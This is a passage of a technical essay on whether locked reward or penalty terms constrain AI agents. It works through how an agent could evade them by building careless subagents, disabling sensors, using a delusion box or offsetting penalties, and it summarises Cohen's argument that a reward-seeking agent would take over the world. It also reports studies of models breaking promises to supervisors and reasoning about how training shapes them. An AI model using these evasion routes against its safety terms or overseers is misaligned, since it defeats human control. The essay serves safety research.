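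If Turner is right, a lock on the reward function protects the training process, but the finished system's motives depend on what it learned. Training under the delivery robot's locked conduct term might produce a system that dislikes breakages in general and so would avoid building a careless robot. The same training might instead produce a system that avoids only the movements that break things, and that habit would not stop it from delegating.

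Some trained systems do seem to pay attention to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) says that a model can earn high reward without any internal concept of reward, but it also describes a test for models that have one. The test concerns a model's beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers trained two copies of a language model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader gives high scores to. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must affect what they do.

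The tested models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the job, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the influence of beliefs about reward had grown during training.

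This is evidence against the view that reward never becomes a goal, though not against Turner's point that it doesn't have to become one. It also doesn't settle whether a model would have a motive to build other agents, because the test doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that wants approval for its own sake resembles the agent that maximizes a signal, and gains nothing from a copy's approval, but one that seeks approval to protect some goal in the world could have a reason to build an agent that doesn't share its restrictions.

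A model's beliefs about what earns reward can also be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognize that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If reward shapes systems as Turner describes, designers would need measurements like these to know what a model had learned from a locked term.

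Some trained models also reason about how training will affect their successors, much as a reward-preserving agent reasons about its later self. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports this in transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. Without any prompting, the model sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. In their examples, the model appears to believe it is protecting goals its developers intended, but they warn that similar reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

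## Which features carry over to a locked reward

A locked term can stay exactly as its designers wrote it and still have no effect on what the agent does, because it influences the agent only when it gives different values to the plans the agent is choosing between. Armstrong's parent agent removes that difference without editing the penalty, so a lock against editing does not prevent it. The parent agent arranges matters so that the penalty is at or near zero for a plan the designers wanted to penalize.

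Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction. Designers assume that the reward function will match their intentions under certain conditions, typically that the agent does not interfere with the function's program or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers when it makes one of those conditions fail, and games the function when it collects unintended reward from it as written. Their methods remove the motive to tamper, but they note that designers still have to specify a good reward function. Under these definitions, Armstrong's parent is gaming its penalty.

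*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates something close to a locked reward, except that a large enough offer can persuade the agent to change it. The agent runs a car factory and loses 10,000 points if its reward function changes. A visitor offers it free cars, worth 2 points each, for rewriting part of that function. Without the penalty, the agent accepts an offer of six cars. With it, the agent turns down 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The penalty compares the agent's own reward function before and after each step, so building a separate machine with a different reward function would not trigger it.

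If the locked term is an indexical impact penalty, Armstrong's construction applies unchanged. Suppose the designers of the robot in the corridor of teleporters lock the whole penalty, including the auxiliary reward, the baseline and the weight. The parent still builds its subagent two moves from a teleporter and then does nothing, and the penalty's two terms still cancel. The lock may make planning easier, since the parent can rely on the formula staying the same until the subagent is ready.

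An agent that can rewrite the rest of its code may also find it easier to restrict itself. Armstrong's robot had to block its own way south for 31 turns. A self-editing robot could instead delete the instruction for moving south, but it would have to make the deletion hard to reverse. Otherwise, the penalty should still count the move as available.

Armstrong didn't discuss locks, so applying his conditions to other kinds of locked term is a matter of inference.

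### Three kinds of locked term

Nayebi's design for agents that accept correction keeps several rewards separate instead of combining them. These rewards illustrate the main possibilities, and two of them are conduct terms. The truthfulness reward is +1 if every sentence the assistant utters is true and −1 otherwise. The deference reward is +1 if the assistant waits for a person's decision and −1 if it goes ahead without it or switches itself off.

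A third reward concerns the state of the world. It subtracts any change in the agent's estimate of the probability that its off-switch works. The fourth is Nayebi's version of attainable utility preservation, which averages the changes in a set of auxiliary values. In the one-round version, these values score states directly, so the penalty is indexical only if the designers choose values that describe the agent's own abilities.

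Nayebi gives the safety rewards enough weight to override the task reward whenever they conflict. A subagent can remove the conflict by lying while the parent tells the truth, so that the parent keeps its full reward for truthfulness and benefits from the lie. The weights alone would not stop this, but Nayebi uses a separate theorem to address agents that such a system builds.

### Who earns the reward and who pays the charge

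Armstrong's first condition is that the agent gets the primary reward no matter who achieves the result. This condition concerns the rest of the reward, so it can hold regardless of what the locked term measures. Many ordinary goals satisfy it. For example, the owner of a delivery robot wants the parcels delivered and may not mind which machine carries them.

The next condition, that the penalty refers to one specific agent, holds for only some locked terms. A world-directed term doesn't meet it, but a conduct term does, as does an attainable utility penalty, so neither of the latter two counts what a subagent does.

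Human reluctance to behave selfishly seems to have a similar gap. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. If people had cared only about how much the recipient ended up with, hiring an agent should have made little difference.

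### When the subagent needs a special program

An attainable utility penalty depends on what the parent could do, so Armstrong's subagent needs a program that responds to the parent's choices.

No such program is necessary with a conduct term, because the term doesn't penalize another agent's acts. The subagent can run any program that gets the job done, without needing to know that the parent has a locked term, and the parent can install that program at any time. If the term also ignores construction, the parent can skip the hardest part of Armstrong's plan, which was arranging the construction around the penalty. An agent too limited to carry out Armstrong's plan might still be able to build a careless courier.

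A world-directed term doesn't depend on the parent's options either, but special programming can't get around it. The subagent can avoid the penalty only by not causing the results that the term counts.

### Doing nothing

Once the subagent is running, the parent wants to avoid any further penalty by doing nothing. Most conduct terms allow this. Under Nayebi's formula, an assistant that never speaks gets the full reward for truthfulness because it has said nothing false. *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* mentions that a stepwise baseline still restricts the subagent in one way, since the parent must always be able to do nothing. A conduct term imposes much the same restriction, because a subagent that forced the parent to break something could trigger the penalty again.

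Designers could try to close this gap by penalizing the parent for omissions, such as failing to stop another robot from breaking a vase. But they would probably penalize only omissions where the parent could have prevented the outcome, so this penalty would depend on the parent's abilities. The parent could avoid it by switching on a careless courier and locking itself in a cupboard, where it couldn't prevent anything.

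A standing charge applies at every step for as long as some state of the world lasts, whatever the parent is doing. With a discount factor of 0.95, a charge of 1 at every step from now on adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, so a parent that leaves a subagent to cause lasting damage loses a lot of reward.

How much an idle parent is penalized depends on the exact form of the term. Nayebi's reward for a working off-switch compares the agent's estimate before and after its action. If designers applied the same formula at every step of a longer run, it would penalize an idle parent only once, when its subagent broke the switch. At the next step the estimate would be the same before and after, although the switch was still broken. A world-directed term with a stepwise inaction baseline is weaker still, since it never penalizes an idle parent.

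### Charging for the building work

Unlike an attainable utility penalty, a conduct term charges for construction only if it mentions construction.

Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the reward function has access to the full record of an agent's actions and observations. Such a function can identify the policy the agent has followed and reward only one policy. In one version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent would get its reward only if it took one step up, stepped to the right and then stopped. This agent can't build anything without losing its reward. But as they point out, it would typically be easier to program the policy directly.

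A less extreme term could penalize the parent whenever it assembles a robot. The parent might then write a program and run it on an existing machine. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent could also persuade a person to do its bidding instead of creating a subagent. Designers could extend the penalty to persuasion, hiring and renting, but then the parent would have trouble getting ordinary help.

An early version of Turner's impact penalty was meant to catch evasive steps in general. It added a large penalty for any action that didn't improve the agent's ability to pursue its own goal, on the assumption that the agent was taking it to get around the impact measure. Armstrong doubted that this could separate an honestly cautious plan from one that released a subagent, because caution also gives up some of the goal. A conduct term would raise a simpler problem, since building a careless courier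 does improve the parent's ability to get parcels delivered, so the rule wouldn't penalize it.

### Charging for foreseen results

A term can discourage a parent from building a subagent without mentioning construction if the parent expects to be penalized for what the subagent will do. The parent then counts that penalty against the plan before any work starts. World-directed terms normally work this way in agents that plan ahead, and Holtman's car factory example shows how this succeeds and how it can fail.

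The factory makes ten petrol cars or ten electric cars per step. Petrol cars are worth 2 points each until people press a button to stop their production, after which each new one subtracts 2 points. Electric cars are always worth 1. The agent can stop work for a step to add a second production line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. It can build a subagent that stops when told to or one that never stops, and either takes one step to build.

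An ordinary reward-maximizing agent builds the subagent that stops making petrol cars after the button press, because it foresees that the other would go on making ten per step and lose it 20 points each time. The same foresight gives it a reason to lobby people to press the button later, so Holtman corrects its reward to make it plan as if nobody will ever press the button. The corrected agent doesn't lobby, but it is also indifferent to which subagent it builds.

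Holtman restores the preference by adding a penalty term. The agent loses 10,000 points in any state from which an agent following the post-press reward function couldn't earn at least 5. A production line that nobody can stop creates such a state, so the agent again builds the version that stops.

But the reward after the button press counts only finished cars. A subagent that makes only petrol engines never triggers a deduction, and Holtman finds that none of his agents has a reason to give such a subagent a stop function. So the locked term can be intact, world-directed and fully foreseen, and still fail to cover a subagent whose product it doesn't count.

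A term based on foreseen results also relies on the parent's forecasts. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent under an impact penalty has an incentive to change its model of the world so that it "believes" its impact is low. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with rewards, because a distorted model can help the agent achieve its goals in the real world, not only collect a signal. An agent that can rewrite everything except a locked term can presumably rewrite its forecasts. The lock would have to protect the part of the agent that makes the predictions, or at least make the term use the same predictions as the agent's planning, so that distorting them would also make the agent plan badly.

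### Whether orders count as conduct

A conduct term makes the parent give up control of its subagent only if orders count as conduct. If only the parent's own movements count, the parent can direct a careless courier move by move without penalty. It then has both the subagent's freedom and full control over it, a combination Armstrong's parent can't have.

The parent would usually want that control. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, even if they have to give something up for it, because they can't be sure which subgoals they will have later. A penalty for giving orders would therefore put the parent at some disadvantage. But the parent could still write a program in advance, and the designers would have to decide which programs count as orders to break things.

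*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, at least for people, honesty depends heavily on the form of the order. Participants watched ten private die rolls and earned money according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. About 95% of those who made their own reports were honest. Others had to tell a machine which number to report for each possible roll, and about 75% of them gave honest instructions. When participants instead chose examples to train the machine, about 50% chose honest ones. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

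The participants setting the dial never had to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, a parent could tell its courier to deliver as many parcels as possible and never mention breaking anything. If the locked term penalizes only explicit orders to break things, this instruction incurs no penalty. To penalize it, the term has to depend on what the parent expected the courier to do, which brings back the problem of protecting its forecasts.

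People's reluctance to cheat is not a fixed formula, and the participants didn't seek out a way around it. In a second study, where delegation was optional, Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated regardless of the kind of instruction they had to give.

The study also compared human and machine helpers. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language that asked for full cheating, about half of the people who received them refused, although they would have earned more by complying. Language models from 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly complied unless the researchers added specific prohibitions. A parent may therefore meet some resistance if it has to persuade people, but a subagent it builds itself will refuse only what the parent builds it to refuse.

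### What counts as a subagent

The last condition is that designers can't list what counts as a subagent. With a reliable list, they could also use a conduct term to hold the parent accountable for everything its subagents do.

Holtman considers a clause that penalizes any unstoppable subagent the agent creates, but finds that it depends on defining "subagent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" with few loopholes. He imagines a hobby club that the agent founds and subsidizes, where people enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. After the button press, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it is less clear whether the agent should disband the club or stop the members from founding another with their own money.

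One reader of Armstrong's posts compared the problem to a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on many things, including the boy's age, and societies have developed complicated rules for such cases. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring in measuring impact. That may be right for a penalty on ability, but the designers of a conduct term have to specify whose act something is.

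A world-directed term avoids this gap because it covers everyone, but designers may still have good reasons to want conduct terms. If a truthfulness term counted every false sentence that anyone spoke, the parent would gain by telling one lie to prevent two others, and it would have a reason to stop people from talking. A conduct term rewards neither. Many people similarly think it is wrong to kill one person to prevent two other killings.

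The table sets out how Armstrong's conditions apply to each locked term.

| Condition | Attainable utility penalty | Conduct term | World-directed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primary reward pays whoever achieves the result | Needed, unless the parent restricts itself instead | Needed if the subagent finishes the job | May hold, but doesn't remove the charge |
| The term names one agent | Yes | Yes | No |
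| The term depends on what the parent could do | Yes, so the subagent needs a conditional program | No, so any program will do | No |
| Inaction costs nothing | Yes with a stepwise baseline; otherwise only while the parent's abilities stay level | Yes, unless the term covers omissions | No, unless it uses a stepwise baseline |
| Building goes unmeasured | Only if the parent's abilities stay level throughout | Yes, unless the term covers building | Yes, but the parent foresees later charges |
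| The parent gives up control | Needed to escape a penalty on gains | Needed only if orders count as conduct | Makes no difference |
| Designers can't list subagents | Prevents a joint penalty | Prevents a charge for subagents' acts | Makes no difference |

### The forbidden square

A small grid world, invented for this comparison, shows how a conduct term affects the parent's choice. The parent earns a reward of 1 when any robot reaches a button, and the discount factor is 0.95. The short route takes 6 steps and crosses a forbidden square at step 3. The locked conduct term subtracts 1 from the parent's reward when it crosses that square itself. The long route takes 20 steps and avoids the square. The parent can also take 4 steps to build a subagent, which then takes the short route.

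The three plans are worth

parent crosses the square: 0.95⁶ − 0.95³ = −0.122

parent takes the long route: 0.95²⁰ = 0.358

subagent crosses the square: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

The term works when the parent can't build a subagent. The parent takes the long route, and no robot steps on the square. If the parent can build a subagent, it does, and a robot crosses the square. It would do so even if construction took much longer, because building the subagent is the better choice whenever it takes fewer than 14 steps.

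A heavier charge doesn't help, because no charge makes a parent that can build a subagent take the long route. If the charge is c, crossing the square is worth 0.735 − 0.857c to the parent. Without a subagent, the parent prefers the long route once c is above about 0.44. The subagent is worth 0.599 whatever the charge, so a parent that can build one prefers that to crossing once c is above about 0.16. A charge between about 0.16 and 0.44 is therefore too small to keep the parent off the square by itself, but large enough to make it build a subagent.

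The result changes if the term is world-directed and penalizes the parent when any robot crosses. The subagent reaches the square at step 7, so building it is worth 0.95¹⁰ − 0.95⁷, or −0.100, and the parent takes the long route. Building the subagent delays both the reward and the penalty by 4 steps, which multiplies the value of crossing by 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The subagent is therefore never the best choice, whatever the size of the penalty. If crossing is worthwhile, the parent does better to cross at once, and if it isn't, the long route is better than crossing either way.

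A conduct term that penalized foreseen results would have a similar effect. If the parent received a penalty of 1 for switching on a subagent that it expected to cross the square, the plan would be worth 0.95¹⁰ − 0.95⁴, or −0.216. The parent would gain nothing by honestly expecting the subagent to avoid the square, because it would then expect the subagent to take the long route and arrive at step 24, four steps later than the parent could arrive by itself.

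Designers could instead leave the conduct term alone and change the primary reward so that the parent itself has to reach the button. The subagent's arrival then earns nothing, and the parent goes back to the long route, which is worth 0.358. This removes the simplest way around the term, but the subagent could still carry the parent to the button, as in Armstrong's answer about the blue button. If the term tracks the parent's position, being carried across the square is penalized as much as walking across it. But if it tracks only the parent's motors, being carried incurs no penalty, and the plan is worth 0.599 again.

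The subagent might also open a better route. Suppose a gate leads to a safe path of 9 steps but opens only from the far side of the forbidden square. The subagent crosses the square and opens the gate. The parent then walks through and reaches the button at step 13, which is worth 0.513. The parent has neither touched the square nor left the last step to another robot.

The requirement to arrive in person is also part of the primary reward, which the lock may not cover. A reward-preserving parent wouldn't remove this requirement, because its current reward doesn't increase when a subagent arrives. A standard agent would rather set the whole unlocked reward to its maximum and ignore the button.

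## Helpers that act on the parent's own reward

The subagent that crosses the forbidden square does what the parent's locked term discourages. Another kind of helper changes the reward the parent receives instead of doing the forbidden task. For example, the delivery robot could build a machine that removes the penalty for breakages from the robot's reward, and then do the careless work itself.

### Who the lock keeps out

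A lock that stops the parent from editing its own reward may not stop anyone else. If the lock is a rule in the parent's code that rejects certain rewrites, a technician with access to the hardware can still change the reward, and so can a robot that the parent built.

Whether the parent wants a helper to do this depends on how it values the future. Suppose the delivery robot can edit neither its reward of 1 per parcel nor its charge of 2 per breakage, but others can. It spends a fifth of the day building a helper, which deletes the charge. The robot then works carelessly for the rest of the day, delivering 8 parcels and breaking 4 things. A standard agent receives 8, compared with 5 for a day of careful work. A reward-preserving agent still counts the breakages, which bring its total to 0, so it doesn't build the helper.

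Other agents may have their own reasons to edit the parent's reward. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes artificial assistants that learn their goals while working alongside people. One agent in such a group may have an incentive to manipulate another's reward function, because that changes how the other behaves. The parent would benefit from a lock against such interference, even if it also had an incentive to get its own helper past the lock.

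### Changing the inputs

A helper can also raise the parent's reward without touching the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function usually has to rely on observations, and its designers assume a certain relationship between these observations and the facts that matter for the task. This relationship can change without tampering, as when a robot turns its head, but an agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relationship outside the intended range. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

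In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

An agent has a reason not to blind itself, because it may need the same observations to find its way around. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the reward function and the agent use different observations. A helper could also weaken it by watching the surroundings and guiding a parent that can no longer see them.

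Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for breakages depends on a sensor, and a helper covers the sensor. Both the standard agent and the reward-preserving agent now expect 8 points from careless work, because the sensor will report no breakages to the current reward function. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no motive to edit that function, but it still has a motive to feed it false information.

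### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an agent that cannot change its own code but completely controls its inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program that can replace what the agent would have observed.

Of four idealized agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has written itself. The agent that maximizes a reward signal between 0 and 1 uses the box to give itself a constant reward of 1. The agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations fakes the evidence of success, and the agent that tries to predict its observations feeds itself a predictable sequence.

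The reward-maximizing agent has to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to this, and r the average reward it expects in such a world if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once

p > 1/(2 − r)

The agent needs to be about 67% sure if honest work would earn 0.5 per step, and about 91% sure if it would earn 0.9. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine design would not prevent this.

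They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its original code, because it gets full reward for as long as that code survives. A goal-seeking agent might hide, remove threats or negotiate to find a safe place to use the box. In their model the agent operates the box itself, but a parent locked out of its own sensors could have a helper operate it.

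### How an agent could come to pursue the signal

Designers usually intend reward to convey information about something else, such as whether a customer is satisfied. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from reward can never fully separate the reward signal from what it represents.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards equally well by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these explanations the distal and the proximal model. The argument then needs six premises:

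1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. Cohen thinks it must, if it is to work out what to do in unfamiliar tasks.

2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates this premise, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.

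4. It can test the two models cheaply. For example, it could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then follow the paper, which rules out the distal model.

5. Some available course of action would give it secure control over its reward. Cohen thinks this would require taking over the world, since people would otherwise intervene.

6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

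Cohen and colleagues hold that no observation can refute the idea that the reward itself was the goal, so no test could rule out the proximal model in the same way. Once the agent controls its reward, it has a reason to spend all remaining resources on protecting that control, even if this only cuts the risk of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of those resources to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

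Locking the reward function doesn't undermine any of the six premises. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that an agent would find it easier to change its own code than to take over the world. Cohen replied that changing the code wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down. So the lock blocks a shortcut that he thinks the agent couldn't rely on anyway.

Cohen gives an example of a helper while discussing whether moderately advanced AI systems could restrain a much more advanced one. The advanced system could offer to run code that creates a helper, which would take over the world and secure maximum reward for all of them. The other systems would have no reason to refuse. They wouldn't need the ability to design the helper or edit their own rewards, so a lock against self-editing wouldn't change their answer.

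### Objections to the premises

The third premise fails for some agents. A chess program could attribute its rewards to its wins, or to a computer on Earth that judges whether it has won. Cohen agrees that the first explanation is so much simpler that the program would never test the second. He expects the difference in simplicity to shrink for agents that need a detailed model of cameras and computers to do their work.

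A host asked whether designers could widen the gap again by covering the camera during training and telling the agent to ignore those readings. Cohen answered that the agent could conclude that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "ignore" button. Enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex to consider, and he would like others to investigate this.

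The fourth premise is weaker for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because each experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. A helper that takes a week to build is worthless to an agent that ignores everything after the next hour. But Cohen warns that the agent might break the clock that ends the hour, so designers have to consider how long breaking it would take.

The whole argument may fail if Turner is right that trained systems needn't pursue reward. Cohen replies that an agent that has to learn new goals as it works must treat some observation as evidence about what to do. For instance, a program that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to watch the score, and it could interfere with whatever displays it. This is a good answer for agents that keep learning their goals after deployment, but it doesn't cover systems whose goals were settled in training.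 Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system may, in effect, aim only to win at chess.

The hosts also raised human evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making them care much about it. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it works slowly and only on real cases. A training algorithm with a model of the world could also test a policy in imagined circumstances, such as a world with sperm banks, before they arise.

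The fifth premise may be false for a long time. Cohen himself doubts that the argument predicts smaller disasters from weaker agents, because an agent that can't keep control of its reward would expect people to switch it off if it tried to take control.

### Steady measurements and false ones

Armstrong's subagents also act on their parents, by weakening them, carrying them or taking their orders. But the attainable utility penalty still measures what it is defined to measure, because a parent that has given away its legs really can't walk to the red button. A helper that covers a breakage sensor makes the measurement false. A better sensor might defeat this helper, but it wouldn't help against a parent that has given away its legs.

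The helpers also need different skills. Armstrong's subagent may have to hold dozens of attainable utilities steady at once, while a helper that controls a reward signal only has to raise one number as high as possible. But if people are watching, it must also keep them from correcting the signal.

### Rewards defined over a model of the world

Designers could try to lock the reward against everyone by isolating or encrypting it, though Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely. Such a lock makes a helper's job harder, but the parent still has the same motive to build a helper.

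Bill Hibbard proposed removing the motive by having the reward function score the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of its latest observation. The agent makes this estimate from its past actions and observations. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the agent has seen where the real diamond is and knows that taping a picture to its lens won't move the diamond, so it gets no reward for doing so. The delivery robot expects to break 4 things whether or not the sensor registers them, so covering the sensor is worth 8 − 8 = 0. It can still gain reward by using a careless courier, because it correctly believes that the courier did the breaking.

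This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. As with changes of reward, an agent that foresees this may try to preserve its model, but one designed to ignore such changes has no incentive to influence its later models. This assumes that the models affect the world only through the agent's own actions. A helper that could read the parent's mind, as Armstrong allows, would violate that assumption, because the parent could then steer the helper by changing its own beliefs.

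The agent's model must also be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Specifying the right reward is harder. Cohen's argument applies to agents that must learn from reward which facts matter. Designers could avoid the problem he describes by writing those facts into the reward function, but Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that he had seen no convincing way to turn a written goal into a program that pursues it as intended.

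### Feedback on a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead changes how the agent learns. A supervisor scores actions by their long-term consequences, and the agent seeks only the highest immediate score. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

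Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for working and 0 for building a helper, and the helper adds 10 to the next score, whichever action is being scored. An agent scored on the action it performs gets 1 for working and 10 for building, so it learns to build. Now suppose the agent performs each action half the time but asks the supervisor to score a separately drawn action. The helper then adds an average of 5 to the score for either action. Working averages 6 and building averages 5, so the agent learns to work. When the scored action is drawn separately and the false bonus is the same for either action, tampering brings no advantage in training, however large the bonus.

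Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
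| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for the better of two learning algorithms. Much of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead, since approval without decoupling already reduced tampering to 18%. The detector only made tampering harder, and the agent learned to get past it, tampering undetected in 46% of episodes. None of these tests involved a second agent.

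Decoupling can fail to remove the motive if an action raises the score only for questions about that same action. Suppose the helper adds its 10 points only when the agent asks about building helpers. Building then scores an average of 5 if the agent builds half the time, which is more than working scores, but only 0.5 if it builds 5% of the time, which is less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could still work when such actions are rare enough. But a helper that stays in place could keep adding 10 points to the score for every later question about building, however rarely the agent builds another.

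The supervisor must also know enough to give accurate scores. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to seek approval for high-level actions, and a single one could start a long series of tampering steps. Building a helper would be such an action. The supervisor would have to judge it by what the helper was going to do, often without seeing the agent build it.

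## Making everything the agent builds carry the lock

An inheritance requirement would make any helper an agent builds carry the parent's own locked term. A supervisor who must approve the building of a helper would then have less to predict. The requirement would apply to both the careless courier and the robot that crosses the forbidden square. Designers could instead make the term world-directed, so that the parent is penalized no matter who crosses. With either change, the parent takes the long route, but the two changes have different side effects.

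### Charging for everyone's crossings

If the term subtracts 1 from the parent's reward each time any robot crosses the square, the parent takes the long route, which is worth 0.358. But suppose a neighbour's robot is going to cross at step 10. If the parent ignores it and takes the long route, the crossing subtracts 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and leaves the parent with about −0.24. If the parent first spends five steps disabling the neighbour's robot, it reaches the button at step 25 with no penalty, which is worth 0.277, so it disables the robot. If the term also counts people who cross, the parent has the same reason to stop them.

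The designers could charge only for crossings beyond the number that would have happened if the parent had never acted. The parent would then not be charged for the neighbour's crossing. But the parent could make that uncharged crossing itself, in the neighbour's place. It disables the robot in five steps, takes the short route and arrives at step 11. There is still only one crossing, so the parent is not charged and the plan is worth 0.569. To prevent this, the term would have to single out the crossings for which the parent is responsible, which would make it a conduct term again.

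### A helper with the same term

Under an inheritance requirement, the parent's conduct term is unchanged, and any helper it builds also loses 1 for crossing the square. The helper therefore takes the long route, setting off after four steps of building and arriving at step 24, which is worth 0.292 to the parent. The parent does better by walking, and it has no reason to disable the neighbour's robot, because it loses reward only for its own crossings.

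Everything the agent builds must carry both the conduct term and the requirement to pass it on. Suppose the first helper carries the term but can build helpers without it. It can spend four steps building a second helper that lacks the term, takes the short route and arrives at step 14. That is worth 0.488 to the parent, more than the long route. Even if the requirement lapsed only after two generations, a third helper could arrive at step 18, which is worth 0.397.

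The inherited term must also refer to whichever agent carries it. If the parent's term subtracts 1 "when the parent crosses", a helper with a copy of that term loses reward when the parent crosses, but not when it crosses itself. Armstrong's suggestion of giving the subagent the parent's whole reward has the same effect, because the penalty still refers to the parent.

Even a correctly inherited penalty term limits each agent separately. If a delivery robot may break one thing a day without penalty, a parent with twenty such robots can have twenty things broken a day without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar worry about several low-impact AIs acting together. A shared daily limit would solve this, but each robot would then be penalized for what the others did, and someone would have to keep a list of the robots sharing the limit.

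### The requirement in its original form

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Corrigibility* that an agent with a shutdown button should build other agents "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands". They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They also want its utility function to make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise have it pursue its normal goal.

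Armstrong was one of the paper's authors, and it tests a version of his technique of utility indifference. The agent acts, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Let U_N be its normal goal and U_S the goal of shutting down safely. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

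The correction f(a) gives the agent the same expected total whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to make a press more or less likely.

It also removes any reason to build machines that obey the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. To add some numbers, suppose the agent scores 100 on its normal goal if the machinery ignores shutdown commands and 99 if it obeys them, because the stop function takes time to write. After someone presses the button, U_S is 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps going.

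With obedient machinery, the correction is 99 − 0 = 99, and the total after a press is 99. With disobedient machinery, the correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the total after a press is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent leaves out the stop function, and would do so even if the loss were a million, because the correction cancels the whole loss. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent never sacrifices any of its normal goal, however little, to keep what it builds under the button's control.

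An agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives, and can rewrite everything except the locked term, could defeat a reward lock in the same way by adding a term that offsets each locked penalty. To prevent this, the lock would have to limit the size of the unlocked part of the reward.

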